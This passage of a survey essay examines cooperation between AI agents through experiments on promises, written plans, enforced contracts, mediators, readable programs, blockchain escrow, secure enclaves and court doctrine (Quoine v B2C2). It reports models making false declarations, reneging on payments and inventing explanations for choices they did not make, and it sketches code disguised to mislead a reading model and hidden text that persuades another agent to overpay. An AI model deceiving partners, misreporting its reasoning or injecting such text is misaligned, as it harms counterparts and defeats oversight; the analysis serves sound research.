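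Declarations seemed to help the group even though many were false. The biosphere ran out in 7 per cent of games with declarations and 40 per cent of games without them. But only 35 per cent of individual agents survived with declarations, compared with 65 per cent without them, and there were slightly more attacks. When agents had a record of their neighbours' honesty, they made false declarations at about the same overall rate but broke promises of peace less often.

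These results are preliminary because the team wrote the paper at a 72-hour workshop and tested only one model. The paper also contradicts itself on whether agents preserve more of the biosphere when they know how much is left. According to the abstract, they do, but in the games that began with a large biosphere, the share preserved fell from 73 to 57 per cent when agents had that information.

### Does a written plan reveal an intention?

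Reading the plan an agent writes before it acts may be a direct way to learn its intention. The July experiment allows a rough test of this. In the three games with only two options, the agents' actions matched their private plans about 82 per cent of the time and their public announcements only about 37 per cent, so the plans were much better evidence of what the agents would do.

However, the experiment's design may have made the plans look more reliable. Each agent saw its plan again just before acting, which may have encouraged it to follow the plan. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues cite work by Poje and colleagues (2024) in which private deliberation increased strategic deception, so asking for a plan may change the behaviour the plan is supposed to reveal.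 They describe their measure as self-reported premeditation and warn that the written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

The researchers' way of identifying planned deviations can also misclassify a conditional plan. Suppose an agent plans to volunteer unless someone else does. It announces that it will volunteer, hears another agent make the same offer and doesn't volunteer. The researchers compare the announcement with both the planned action and the final action. The announcement matches the plan but not the final action, so they would call this an impulsive deviation, even though the agent followed its plan exactly. This could explain some of GPT-5.2's results in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where fewer than 5 per cent of its broken promises counted as planned.

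Models' explanations of their actions can be even less reliable. In one example from April, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". The experimenters had assigned that announcement, so the model had made up a strategy to explain a choice that wasn't its own. In another example, Qwen3-30B argued that it should keep its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded action was to catch five.

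More general research on models' written reasoning has found that it sometimes omits a hint or instruction that demonstrably changed the model's answer. But it can also reveal misconduct that would be hard to detect from actions alone, especially when the model can't do the task without working through it in writing. Some developers show users only a filtered version of this reasoning, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

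An agent that writes accurate plans in private may stop doing so once other agents can read them. The agents in the July experiment had no reason to lie in their plans because, according to the prompt, no other player would see them. In the data deal, if A sends only when B's written plan is to send, B's owner gains by having B write that plan and then withhold its half, so the plan would become cheap talk too.

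## Experiments with language models: enforced contracts and readable programs

An agent that can't trust another's promises or written plans can ask for a contract instead. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with three other ways of supporting cooperation between language models. One of its four games has the same payoffs as the data deal, although the models saw only neutral labels for the actions.

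The second is a three-agent version of Public Goods in which each agent contributes one unit or nothing. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

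The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. Without an arrangement to support cooperation, the models nearly always defected. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time, though only about a fifth of the time in Public Goods. Qwen3-30B and Gemini without reasoning also defected, although earlier work had blamed reasoning models for failing to cooperate.

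### How the agents made their contracts

The agents designed the contracts themselves. For each action, a contract set an amount that an agent taking that action would either collect from the others or pay to them. Each agent proposed a contract and then voted for every proposal it approved of, and a random draw settled ties. The winning contract took effect only if all the agents signed it, and software then adjusted their scores.

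In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts gave agents a positive reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the shortfall to Qwen3-30B, whose contracts made cooperation an equilibrium but no better than defecting. With these payoffs, that happens only when the contract's payments exactly cancel the gain of 1 from defecting.

Agents could also propose a mediator, a program that chooses an action for any agent that delegates to it, following a published plan that depends on how many agents delegate. A good plan for the data deal is to send for both agents if both delegate, and to withhold if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator withholds for A, as A would have done anyway. A can therefore delegate safely without knowing what B intends. Delegating would not be safe if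 the mediator sent even for a single delegating agent.

The other two arrangements relied on agents' records. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round. In one version they saw their new partner's recent record, and in the other they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

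### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish agents can cooperate under all of these arrangements. If every agent prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of the original game, the agents can reach that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a contract or a mediator. If another round is likely enough, they can also reach it through repetition, or through reputation with the longer records.

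The proof relies on a threat to return to the worse equilibrium. For contracts, each agent that does its part collects a payment from every other agent that is larger than any gain from deviating. Doing its part is then its best choice whatever the others do, and the payments cancel when everyone complies. Every agent proposes this contract, votes for no other, and returns to the worse equilibrium if the group adopts something else. Reputation requires the longer records because an agent that withheld from a known cheat would otherwise look like a cheat itself.

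But the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If every agent expects the others to reject the contract and defect, none of them can gain by signing it.

The average payoffs differed widely. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
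| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Most of contracts' lead over mediation came from the Public Goods game, and repetition did best in the Trust Game. The reported margins of error overlap between contracts and mediation, and between mediation and repetition, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Reputation did worse than all three in every game.

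One reason for the differences is that each agent has less to work out under contracts. The group needs only one good proposal, and once everyone has signed it, each agent can easily find its best action. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's vote. Under repetition or reputation, each agent has to devise its own strategy and guess whether the others' strategies are compatible with it. A language model that classified the agents' written reasoning found uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies in 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other arrangement.

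The models also used records badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. The longer records reduced cooperation, although the proof depends on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the shorter records, the average score fell from 0.54 when the chance of another round was 70 per cent to 0.32 when it was 90 per cent. In theory, a good reputation should be worth more when agents expect to play for longer.

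GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains why mediation scored lower than contracts. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice but still randomised to stay unpredictable.

The ranking was quite different in a Stag Hunt added as a check. The agents averaged 3.7 points out of 5 without any arrangement, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators, 4.8 with repetition and at least 4.9 with either kind of reputation. A good record can give agents the confidence in each other that this game requires. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may have been too complicated for the weaker models.

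### What selection for higher payoffs did

The researchers also simulated users switching to models that earned more. The population started with equal shares of the six models, and the more successful ones gained share over 1,000 steps. Without any arrangement, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to about 1.00 with mediators or contracts. (The researchers didn't run this simulation for reputation.)

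Success in the original mix poorly predicted which models would last. In Public Goods with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at first and the second-lowest at the end.

Contracts also moved payoffs from some models to others. In the original mix of models, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 with contracts, above the 1 that full cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged only 0.56. Contract payments cancel out when all agents take the same action, so an agent can score above 1 only if another agent acts differently and loses as a result. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice, which mattered less once the models that occasionally defected had become rarer.

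The simulation selected only among six existing models, none of which the researchers had trained or instructed to deceive. In the population models of secret handshakes, cooperation collapsed when a new type appeared that imitated the cooperators. No new type could appear in this simulation, so the high final scores don't show that cooperation would survive such an imitator.

### A board game with payments that agents can break

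The agents in CoopEval couldn't talk to each other. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026), two agents negotiate in ordinary language and depend on payments due later.

They play a game called CT-Bench on a four-by-four board whose squares are mostly red or blue. Both agents start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the few green squares. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't reach it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six steps and leaves 10 chips, so the two agents can score at most 140 together.

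In the main version, where agents can't exchange chips in advance, an agent agrees to spend its own chips on some of its partner's later steps, but it can refuse when the time comes. Refusing saves a chip worth 5 points but may leave the partner with nothing. An agent is most tempted to refuse when it has already secured its own route and controls the last squares before the goal.

The researchers told the agents to be selfish and tested three kinds of contract, each layered on top of these breakable payments:

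| Contract | What the agents agree on | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled to code | Which squares each will pay for | A judge model turns the agreement into a list that both agents confirm, and software makes the payments |
| Natural language | Which squares each will pay for | The conversation itself is the contract, and the judge rereads it before each move |
| Points | How many points an agent gives its partner for reaching the goal | Software transfers the points at the end |

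Under a compiled contract, an agent that had no chip left for a payment it owed immediately scored 0.

On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a compiled contract and 46 per cent with a natural-language contract. Across all boards, points contracts made little difference. Both agents finished in 62 per cent of games with them and 60 per cent without. An agent with a points contract may gain from its partner's success, but it can still refuse each payment along the way.

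### Why natural-language contracts did worse

Contracts in both forms covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each agent, so less generous terms don't explain why natural-language contracts did worse. But each agent needed two chips from the other on these boards, so most pairs had to make further deals during play.

Agents with compiled contracts proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural-language contracts. When agents decided against a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time if it was in natural language and 74 per cent if it was compiled. The agents seem to have relied on contracts that didn't cover everything they needed.

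The process of compiling a contract may have helped here. Both agents had to confirm a short list of the covered squares, which probably made gaps easier to notice. An agent with a natural-language contract had only a long conversation to consult.

Errors by the judge are an unlikely explanation. The judge approved 1,155 moves as covered by the contract, and only 3 of those approvals were wrong, because it confused one square with another nearby. This check doesn't count moves that the judge wrongly refused. But in a version of the game with ordinary trades, agents made almost the same number of moves under both kinds of contract, so wrongful refusals were probably rare.

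In these games, each model played against a copy of itself, usually once per board and type of contract. Only GPT-4.1 played each combination five times. With its extra games included, the share of games in which both agents finished changed by 10 percentage points for natural-language contracts and by about 3 points or less for the other two types. The ranking of the contract types stayed the same.

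Contracts also rarely benefited both agents when one could reach the goal alone. On those boards, compiled contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68 per cent but didn't significantly change the stronger agent's score. The stronger agent could have demanded more for its help, but almost half of these contracts gave both agents the same number of squares.

### Reliable and unreliable partners

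The researchers also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the boards where each agent needs the other. Without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 made all 81 of the payments it owed GPT-4.1, while Qwen3-30B made only 6 of 133. Averaged over both orders of play, the scores were:

| Partner | Contract | GPT-4.1's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 70.0 | 61.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Compiled | 59.5 | 60.4 |
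| Haiku 4.5 | Natural language | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 1.6 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | Compiled | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | Natural language | 24.3 | 36.6 |

A compiled contract made the partnership between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B, which had been almost worthless, good for both sides. GPT-4.1 didn't need to find out whether Qwen3-30B meant to pay, because the software made the payments. This is some of the most direct evidence that enforcement can replace knowledge of a partner's intentions.

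With Haiku, the compiled contract lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 10 points and did not raise Haiku's. Part of GPT-4.1's lead without a contract came from reneging on about a quarter of its payments to Haiku. But the two agents' combined score also fell, from about 132 to 120, so the contract also wasted points they could have earned without it. Han's models of commitment suggest a policy that fits both results: trust partners that look reliable and sign contracts with the rest. To follow this policy, GPT-4.1 would have needed a way to tell Haiku from Qwen3-30B beforehand.

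### What the enforcer doesn't see

Enforcement in both studies was close to perfect. The software detected every action and never missed a payment, and the judge in CT-Bench rarely approved a move by mistake. The results therefore show how valuable enforcement is when it works, but not how well contracts hold up against an agent that hides its breaches.

An extension of CoopEval could test this by having the software miss half of all breaches. In the data deal, a charge of 2 would then be too small to deter withholding, so many contracts that worked before should fail. The experiment would also show whether agents respond by writing larger penalties.

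CT-Bench includes one test with hidden information. Agents can normally see each other's position, chips and best route, but in this test two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated without seeing them. On boards where one agent could finish alone, that agent secured 12.9 more points than it gave when it could see how much its partner needed help, but only 5.1 more when it couldn't. The weaker agent therefore got better terms when the information was hidden, much as the theory of bargaining with private preferences would suggest. The researchers didn't measure whether the agents lied about the hidden information.

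False claims can affect a contract even when nothing is hidden. In one sample negotiation on a board where neither agent could finish alone, the blue agent claimed that it could reach the goal without help. Although the red agent had information showing this was false, it accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer. The claim may have been a mistake, since the blue agent had just listed the red chips it was missing. The final contract still included the extra chip, and the software would have enforced that term like the others.

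In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) study contracts that can't cover everything an agent does. They extend the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt so that each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect and also whether to put in high or low effort, which nobody else can observe.

The data deal has this problem if preparing a file carefully lowers the sender's payoff by 0.5 and raises the recipient's by 1. A contract can make both agents send their files, which gives each a payoff of 2. If both also prepared their files carefully, each would get 2.5. But each agent gets 0.5 more by being careless, whatever the other does, and the enforcer can't see whether a file was prepared carefully, so both agents are careless and get 2.

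Huang and colleagues prove that such a loss remains whenever a contract has to treat different situations alike and, in some of them, the best outcome isn't an equilibrium for selfish agents. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the practical question is how often it holds. They accept that it fails if a contract can cover every contingency or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, but they consider complete contracts unrealistic.

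The proposed remedy is to build agents that value others' payoffs. In the example above, an agent would take care if it valued its partner's payoff more than half as much as its own. In simulations where language models shared a limited resource, such agents earned more as a group and depleted the resource less often than selfish ones, whatever kind of contract was in place. The models also negotiated contracts that were better than no contract but fell well short of the best possible.

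This remedy makes intentions matter again, because selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones. Huang and colleagues therefore call for ways to certify an agent's cooperativeness to the parties it deals with.

### Language models that read each other's code

Program equilibrium is another way for agents to cooperate without an enforcer, if they can understand each other's programs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why this is so difficult for ordinary neural networks. A network may have billions of parameters, and two networks that behave alike can have completely different ones. If each network also took the other's parameters as input, each would have to grow to accommodate the other.

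Their solution is to write each agent's strategy as ordinary source code and have a language model read it. The model interprets the code roughly as a human programmer might, whereas the programs built on Löb's theorem would prove what the code will do. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with doing this first, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which examined how language models play when they can see each other's source code.

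In Lin and colleagues' method, a model reads the other agent's program and writes the best reply it can. It runs the new program, sees any errors and the resulting score, and revises the code. The two agents take turns doing this. The experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini, and in every game the agents had a common interest.

One of these was the Climbing Game, in which each agent gets 11 if both choose the first of three actions, but loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. An agent that is unsure about its partner might well avoid the first action, but one that has read its partner's code knows whether the action is safe. The agents both settled on the first action almost immediately, and they also found the best outcome in two similar games.

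The method was less stable in a foraging game, where two agents had to move around a grid and collect food together. Some of the programs didn't run, and performance fell in the later steps. The method then returns the pair of programs with the highest combined score. That works when the agents share a goal, but a selfish owner might reject a program that was better for the pair than for the owner.

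There would be a deeper problem in the data deal, because the language model reads B's code while it writes A's program, but A's finished program doesn't read any code. If B's finished program doesn't read code either, A's best reply is always to withhold, and the same is true for B. To support cooperation, the models would have to write programs that check each other's code, as Tennenholtz's does. Tewolde and colleagues list games with readable programs among the mechanisms that future work could add to CoopEval.

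Lin and colleagues justify showing agents the full code by pointing to settings where nobody has a reason to deceive. But B has a reason in the data deal, where it could name a function "send if they send", describe it that way in a comment, and write it to withhold every time. A program that relied on proofs would ignore the name and the comment, but they might mislead a language model. A direct test would give models programs disguised this way and count how often the models send. If A sends whenever the disguise works, B gains more from a disguised program than from a truly conditional one once the disguise works more than half the time.

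## Automated contracts in use: blockchains, secure hardware and the courts

Agents outside the laboratory can't count on the near-perfect enforcement of the language-model experiments, but they can use a program on a blockchain, a protected chip or a court. Each of these reduces what one agent needs to know about the other, but the other can still lie about something.

### An escrow for the data deal

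A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single party can alter it. A smart contract is a program stored on that record. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code, without anyone's permission. One use is escrow, in which a third party holds something of value until the parties have met a condition.

Suppose A and B use a smart contract as their escrow. Each encrypts its half of the data and sends the encrypted file to the other, which can't read it without the key. Each then deposits 1.5 with the contract and records a fingerprint of its key. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file or key, and in practice no other file or key produces the same one. Once both have deposited, each has a day to publish a key that matches its fingerprint. At the deadline, the contract returns the deposit of any agent that has published its key. If an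 agent hasn't, its deposit goes to the other.

The payoffs are the same as under the contract with a penalty of 1.5, so each agent does best to publish its key, even if it can already read the other's half. A therefore doesn't need to know B's intention, program or even owner. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) cites a 2019 design by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari for trading digital goods without a mediator, which also takes deposits from both sides.

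### What the code can't check

B can still lie about the file by encrypting random numbers instead of the data. Its key still matches the fingerprint and the contract returns its deposit, so B gets 3 and A gets 0. If the firm that sold the data has published a fingerprint of each half, A could prove that B sent the wrong file, but A would have to do so without putting the data on a public record. If B collected the data itself, there is no published fingerprint to check the file against.

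The agents could instead appoint an inspector to test both files and report the results to the contract. Programmers call a source of outside facts for a smart contract an oracle. A would then have to trust the inspector instead of B. B could send a worthless file and bribe the inspector to approve it, which would earn B 3 instead of 2 before the bribe. If the inspector also falsely reported that A's file was worthless, B would collect A's deposit and get 4.5. B could therefore pay up to 2.5 for the two false reports. With deposits of 10, it could pay up to 11. A larger deposit, which can make up for breaches that an enforcer misses, also makes it more profitable to corrupt the enforcer.

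With five inspectors and a majority vote, B would have to bribe three of them. But if anyone can register as an inspector under a new name, B's owner could run three of the five itself.

New names also undermine records of past conduct. A market might let agents with long, clean records trade without a deposit. One owner could open two accounts and exchange worthless files between them a hundred times, giving both perfect records because the contract would register a hundred completed deals. Either account could then trade without a deposit, cheat a partner once and get 3 instead of the 1 it would get without a deal, so the record protects partners only if faking it costs more than 2.

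### Contracts that respond to other contracts

An escrow can also fail because of a contract that A doesn't know about. Suppose a competitor, C, wants to keep B's half from A and deploys a second smart contract that pays B 0.6 if B forfeits its deposit in the escrow. B now gets 3 − 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 by withholding its key, so it does. B doesn't have to trust C, because C's contract reads the outcome of the escrow from the blockchain and pays automatically. A deposit above 1.6 would have stopped B from withholding its key, but A had no reason to ask for one, and C could have offered B more. A still collects B's deposit and ends up with 1.5.

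Other side contracts work only if the victim knows about them. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) models a smart contract as an extra move before the game, in which a player binds itself to a strategy. If only one player can do this, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other player responds to it. Committing first gains a player nothing in the data deal, because B withholds if A binds itself to send.

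The result changes if B can deploy a contract after A, and A's contract can depend on B's. A could bind itself to send only if B's contract binds B to send, which would give each agent 2. But A could just as easily require B's contract to pay A 0.99 as well. B should still comply, as with a signing fee of that size, and A would take nearly all the gain.

Researchers call this exploitative use of commitment a Stackelberg attack. According to *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), such attacks are especially potent because one player's contract can depend on what another player has committed to. In its example, one of several vendors deploys a contract, and every other agent's best option is to comply, even though a buyer that complies gets nothing. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) studies such attacks on auctions and on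 the fees that blockchain users pay, and *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) examines which games stay the same when players can make commitments of this kind.

A public blockchain suits these attacks because everyone can read the commitment, which makes it rare for anyone to misread it slightly, an error that in theory can make a commitment worthless. Offering an escrow with equal terms doesn't protect B either, because A can first deploy a contract that binds it to reject every other arrangement.

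### Proving which program is running

The code and data of an ordinary smart contract are public, so it is poorly suited to processing secrets. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is part of a computer chip that runs a program in isolation, so even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements in which this protection reduced the performance of Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent, little enough to run language models inside an enclave.

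An enclave can also prove to outsiders which program it is running, through remote attestation. Suppose B runs its agent in an enclave and A wants to check it. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. A sends a fresh random number, and the chip uses its built-in secret key to sign the fingerprint and the number together. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the program B has published. The random number stops B from replaying an old answer.

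This fills a gap in the theory of agents that read each other's programs, which assumes that an agent runs the program it shows. A now has to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of B, and that trust isn't always justified. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extracted secrets from enclaves by observing the timing of memory use, the pattern of memory access, or work that a processor does in advance and then discards.

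Attestation lets A check which program B is running, but A still has to work out what that program will do. If the program is a page of readable code, A can work out when it will send. If it's a large neural network, the fingerprint shows only that B is running a particular set of billions of numbers. That is still useful if an independent tester has examined the same network, because B can't pass the test with one network and trade with another. But the network's behaviour also depends on its instructions. B's owner might keep these private, and even if A can read them, the network might not follow them in a situation that nobody has tested.

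A better arrangement doesn't let the network make the most important decisions. The agents can be neural networks that argue freely inside the enclave, while a short program decides what leaves it. A then needs to understand only that program.

### A non-disclosure agreement between agents

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem for inventors looking for investors. An investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes solving this by having AI agents negotiate in an enclave. The name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement).

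Suppose an invention is worth 100 with outside investment and 50 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps the 50. With an enclave, the investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor's agent reveals the whole invention to the investor's agent. The agents negotiate a price, and if both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either declines, the enclave deletes everything. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain of 50 equally, so the price is 75 and each side is 25 better off. The inventor doesn't need to know whether the investor is honest, because the investor can no longer steal the idea.

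The same arrangement would help with the data deal. Each agent could read the other's whole file before accepting, so a file of random numbers would no longer go undetected.

Stephenson and colleagues considered having the inventor use cryptography to prove facts about the invention without revealing it. But a buyer has to know which facts to ask about. They imagine someone who buys a machine after seeing proof that it can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, and then receives an elephant. An agent that can inspect the whole invention avoids this mistake.

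An enclave does not prevent lies about preferences. The model assumes that what the inventor could earn alone is known, but in practice only the inventor may know it. An inventor that could earn 50 might tell its agent to claim 90. An equal split of the apparent gain of 10 would then set the price at 95 instead of 75. The investor can likewise give its agent a low budget to commit to not paying more. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the inventor could respond by revealing only part of the invention, or that the agents could inspect the budget first.

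The inventor can also lie about the invention itself. An agent in an enclave can run software or check a proof, but it can't repeat a laboratory experiment, so it may accept fabricated results.

Stephenson and colleagues allow for agents that make mistakes. If the investor's agent offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses, and if it offers too much, the budget limits the loss. In their example, the most valuable inventions are worth 1 and the inventor receives 60 per cent of the value. The investor gains on average as long as its agent's errors are smaller than 0.4 without a budget limit, or 0.6 with one. But these errors are random and independent of the invention. An inventor could hide text in its documents that persuades the investor's agent to overpay, and such errors would always favour the inventor. The budget would still cap the loss on a single deal, but the investor could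 no longer expect good and bad deals to balance out.

When an invention is valuable enough to tempt the companies that run the enclaves, the proposal divides it among several of them so that at least *k* must collude to reconstruct it. Suppose each breach has a 20 per cent chance of detection and a company that is caught loses *C*. The paper gives two conflicting formulas for the safe value. If the companies escape only if all *k* breaches go undetected, one company can safely hold a secret worth up to a quarter of *C*. Requiring three companies to collude raises this limit to about 2.9 times *C*, and requiring five raises it to about 10 times *C*. The inventor should withhold anything worth more than the limit.

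The agents also have to judge whether an enclave is secure before they reveal anything in it. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) studies how language-model agents respond to evidence about an enclave's guarantees. An agent could give the invention away by trusting forged evidence or miss the deal by distrusting genuine evidence.

### Committing to forget

Deleting the session when a deal fails is a commitment to forget. Schlegel and Sun study such commitments in general by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories, where others can see who has taken it. Ordinary software could keep a hidden copy of data that was supposedly erased, but an enclave can prevent this.

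They illustrate their solution to Arrow's problem with a defector selling a list of names to a foreign intelligence service. The service pays into escrow, then reads and checks the list. If it doesn't want the list, it takes the pill and gets its money back. It can also require the seller to take the pill after a sale, so that the seller can't sell the names again.

Forgetting can also stand in for a promise about future prices. A shop sells the same product to the same customer on two days. The customer would pay up to some amount *v*, which is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.3, then 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Customers know this, so those with *v* between 0.3 and 0.6 refuse the first offer, even though they would gain from it, to avoid revealing that they would pay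 more. The shop earns

0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

on average. A shop that forgets its customers charges 0.5 each day, and half of all customers buy both times, so it earns 0.5.

The customers lose more from this than the shop gains. Their average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so the combined gain of shop and customers falls from 0.775 to 0.75. Some customers who would have bought once at 0.3 now never buy. A commitment to forget protects customers' information but doesn't necessarily leave them better off.

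Forgetting can even help a bargainer. In another example, a buyer would pay up to 12,000 dollars for a carpet that the seller values at 2,000. The seller asks for 10,000 and the buyer offers 4,000. Each may pretend to be too stubborn to give in, which wastes time. If the buyer takes a pill that keeps erasing their memory of the negotiation, the seller's refusals have no effect, so the seller accepts 4,000. This avoids the delay, but the seller loses most of their share of the gain.

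Erasing an agent's memory doesn't protect the other side's secrets if the agent's owner can repeat the negotiation. Suppose an investor's agent remembers only whether a negotiation succeeded. The investor could run the negotiation with a budget of 10, then 20, then 30, until it found the lowest price the inventor would accept. Schlegel and Sun refer to research on one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets. An inventor that relies on an enclave also needs a guarantee that the program will run only once, because attestation shows which program is running but not how often it has run before.

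### What a court needs to know

A court can hear evidence about matters that no program can check, such as whether a file was any good. It doesn't usually need to know what the parties privately intended. Common-law courts, including those of England, Australia and Singapore, ask what the parties' words and conduct would reasonably have conveyed. As the Singapore Court of Appeal explained in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), contracts would be intolerably uncertain if a party could escape by claiming that it had privately meant something else. If B agrees to send its half while secretly planning to withhold it, B is still bound by the contract and breaches it by withholding.

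A party's private knowledge matters in some cases of mistake. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a farmer showed a racehorse trainer a sample of new oats and sold him the oats. The trainer had wanted old oats and refused to accept the new ones. The court held that his mistake about their age didn't free him from the contract, even if the farmer knew of it. But if the farmer knew that the trainer thought the contract promised old oats, the trainer's mistake would be about the terms. The farmer then couldn't hold him to terms he knew the trainer hadn't accepted.

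Fraud can also affect whether a contract holds, but keeping quiet about the other side's mistake isn't fraud. Suppose B's data covers eight years and A assumes it covers ten. B can usually say nothing and hold A to the contract, but if B tells A that the data covers ten years, A may be able to escape it. The law therefore allows some conduct that a partner would resent. A can protect itself by asking how many years the data covers or by writing the number into the contract.

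### Quoine v B2C2

These rules assume that somebody was thinking when the parties made the contract, but in Quoine nobody was. Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people traded cryptocurrencies, and its program placed about 98 per cent of the orders that kept the market supplied. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, so it stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin, and by 19 April few orders were left.

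Two customers had borrowed ether to trade with. Because the market was nearly empty, the exchange's software wrongly determined that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The only remaining offers came from a trading firm called B2C2. Its software relied on prices from the market, so its director Maxime Boonen had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

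Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known of the mistake.

Four of the five judges disagreed. In their view, the customers had made no mistake about the terms, because both programs had worked as designed and agreed on a price. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances, like the trainer's mistake about the oats.

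The majority then considered whose knowledge would have mattered if the mistake had been the right kind. B2C2's software was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input. The judges therefore considered what its programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he had set the price to take advantage of such a mistake. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

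Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought a court should ask what Boonen would have believed if he had known the circumstances of the trades. Boonen's email to Quoine the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", showed that he would have thought Quoine's system had broken down. Mance would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades, since B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as it saw them and nobody argued that cancelling them would harm anyone else.

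The majority's rule has the advantage of certainty. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results. A buyer may also resell within minutes what it has received, and B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that a court can refuse to cancel a trade when cancelling it would hurt an innocent third party.

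The rule is much harder to apply to language models. Suppose B's owner tells its agent only to get good deals. A's agent misplaces a decimal point, and B's agent notices and accepts at once. The people who built B's agent never thought about this price, and its owner learns of the deal a day later. If a court looks only for a person who knew of the mistake, it may not find one, even though B's agent described the mistake in its written reasoning. Mance's test would still work, because it depends on what a person would have concluded from the facts. The majority's reasoning was about deterministic programs, so it doesn't settle the question. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might have "a mind of its own".

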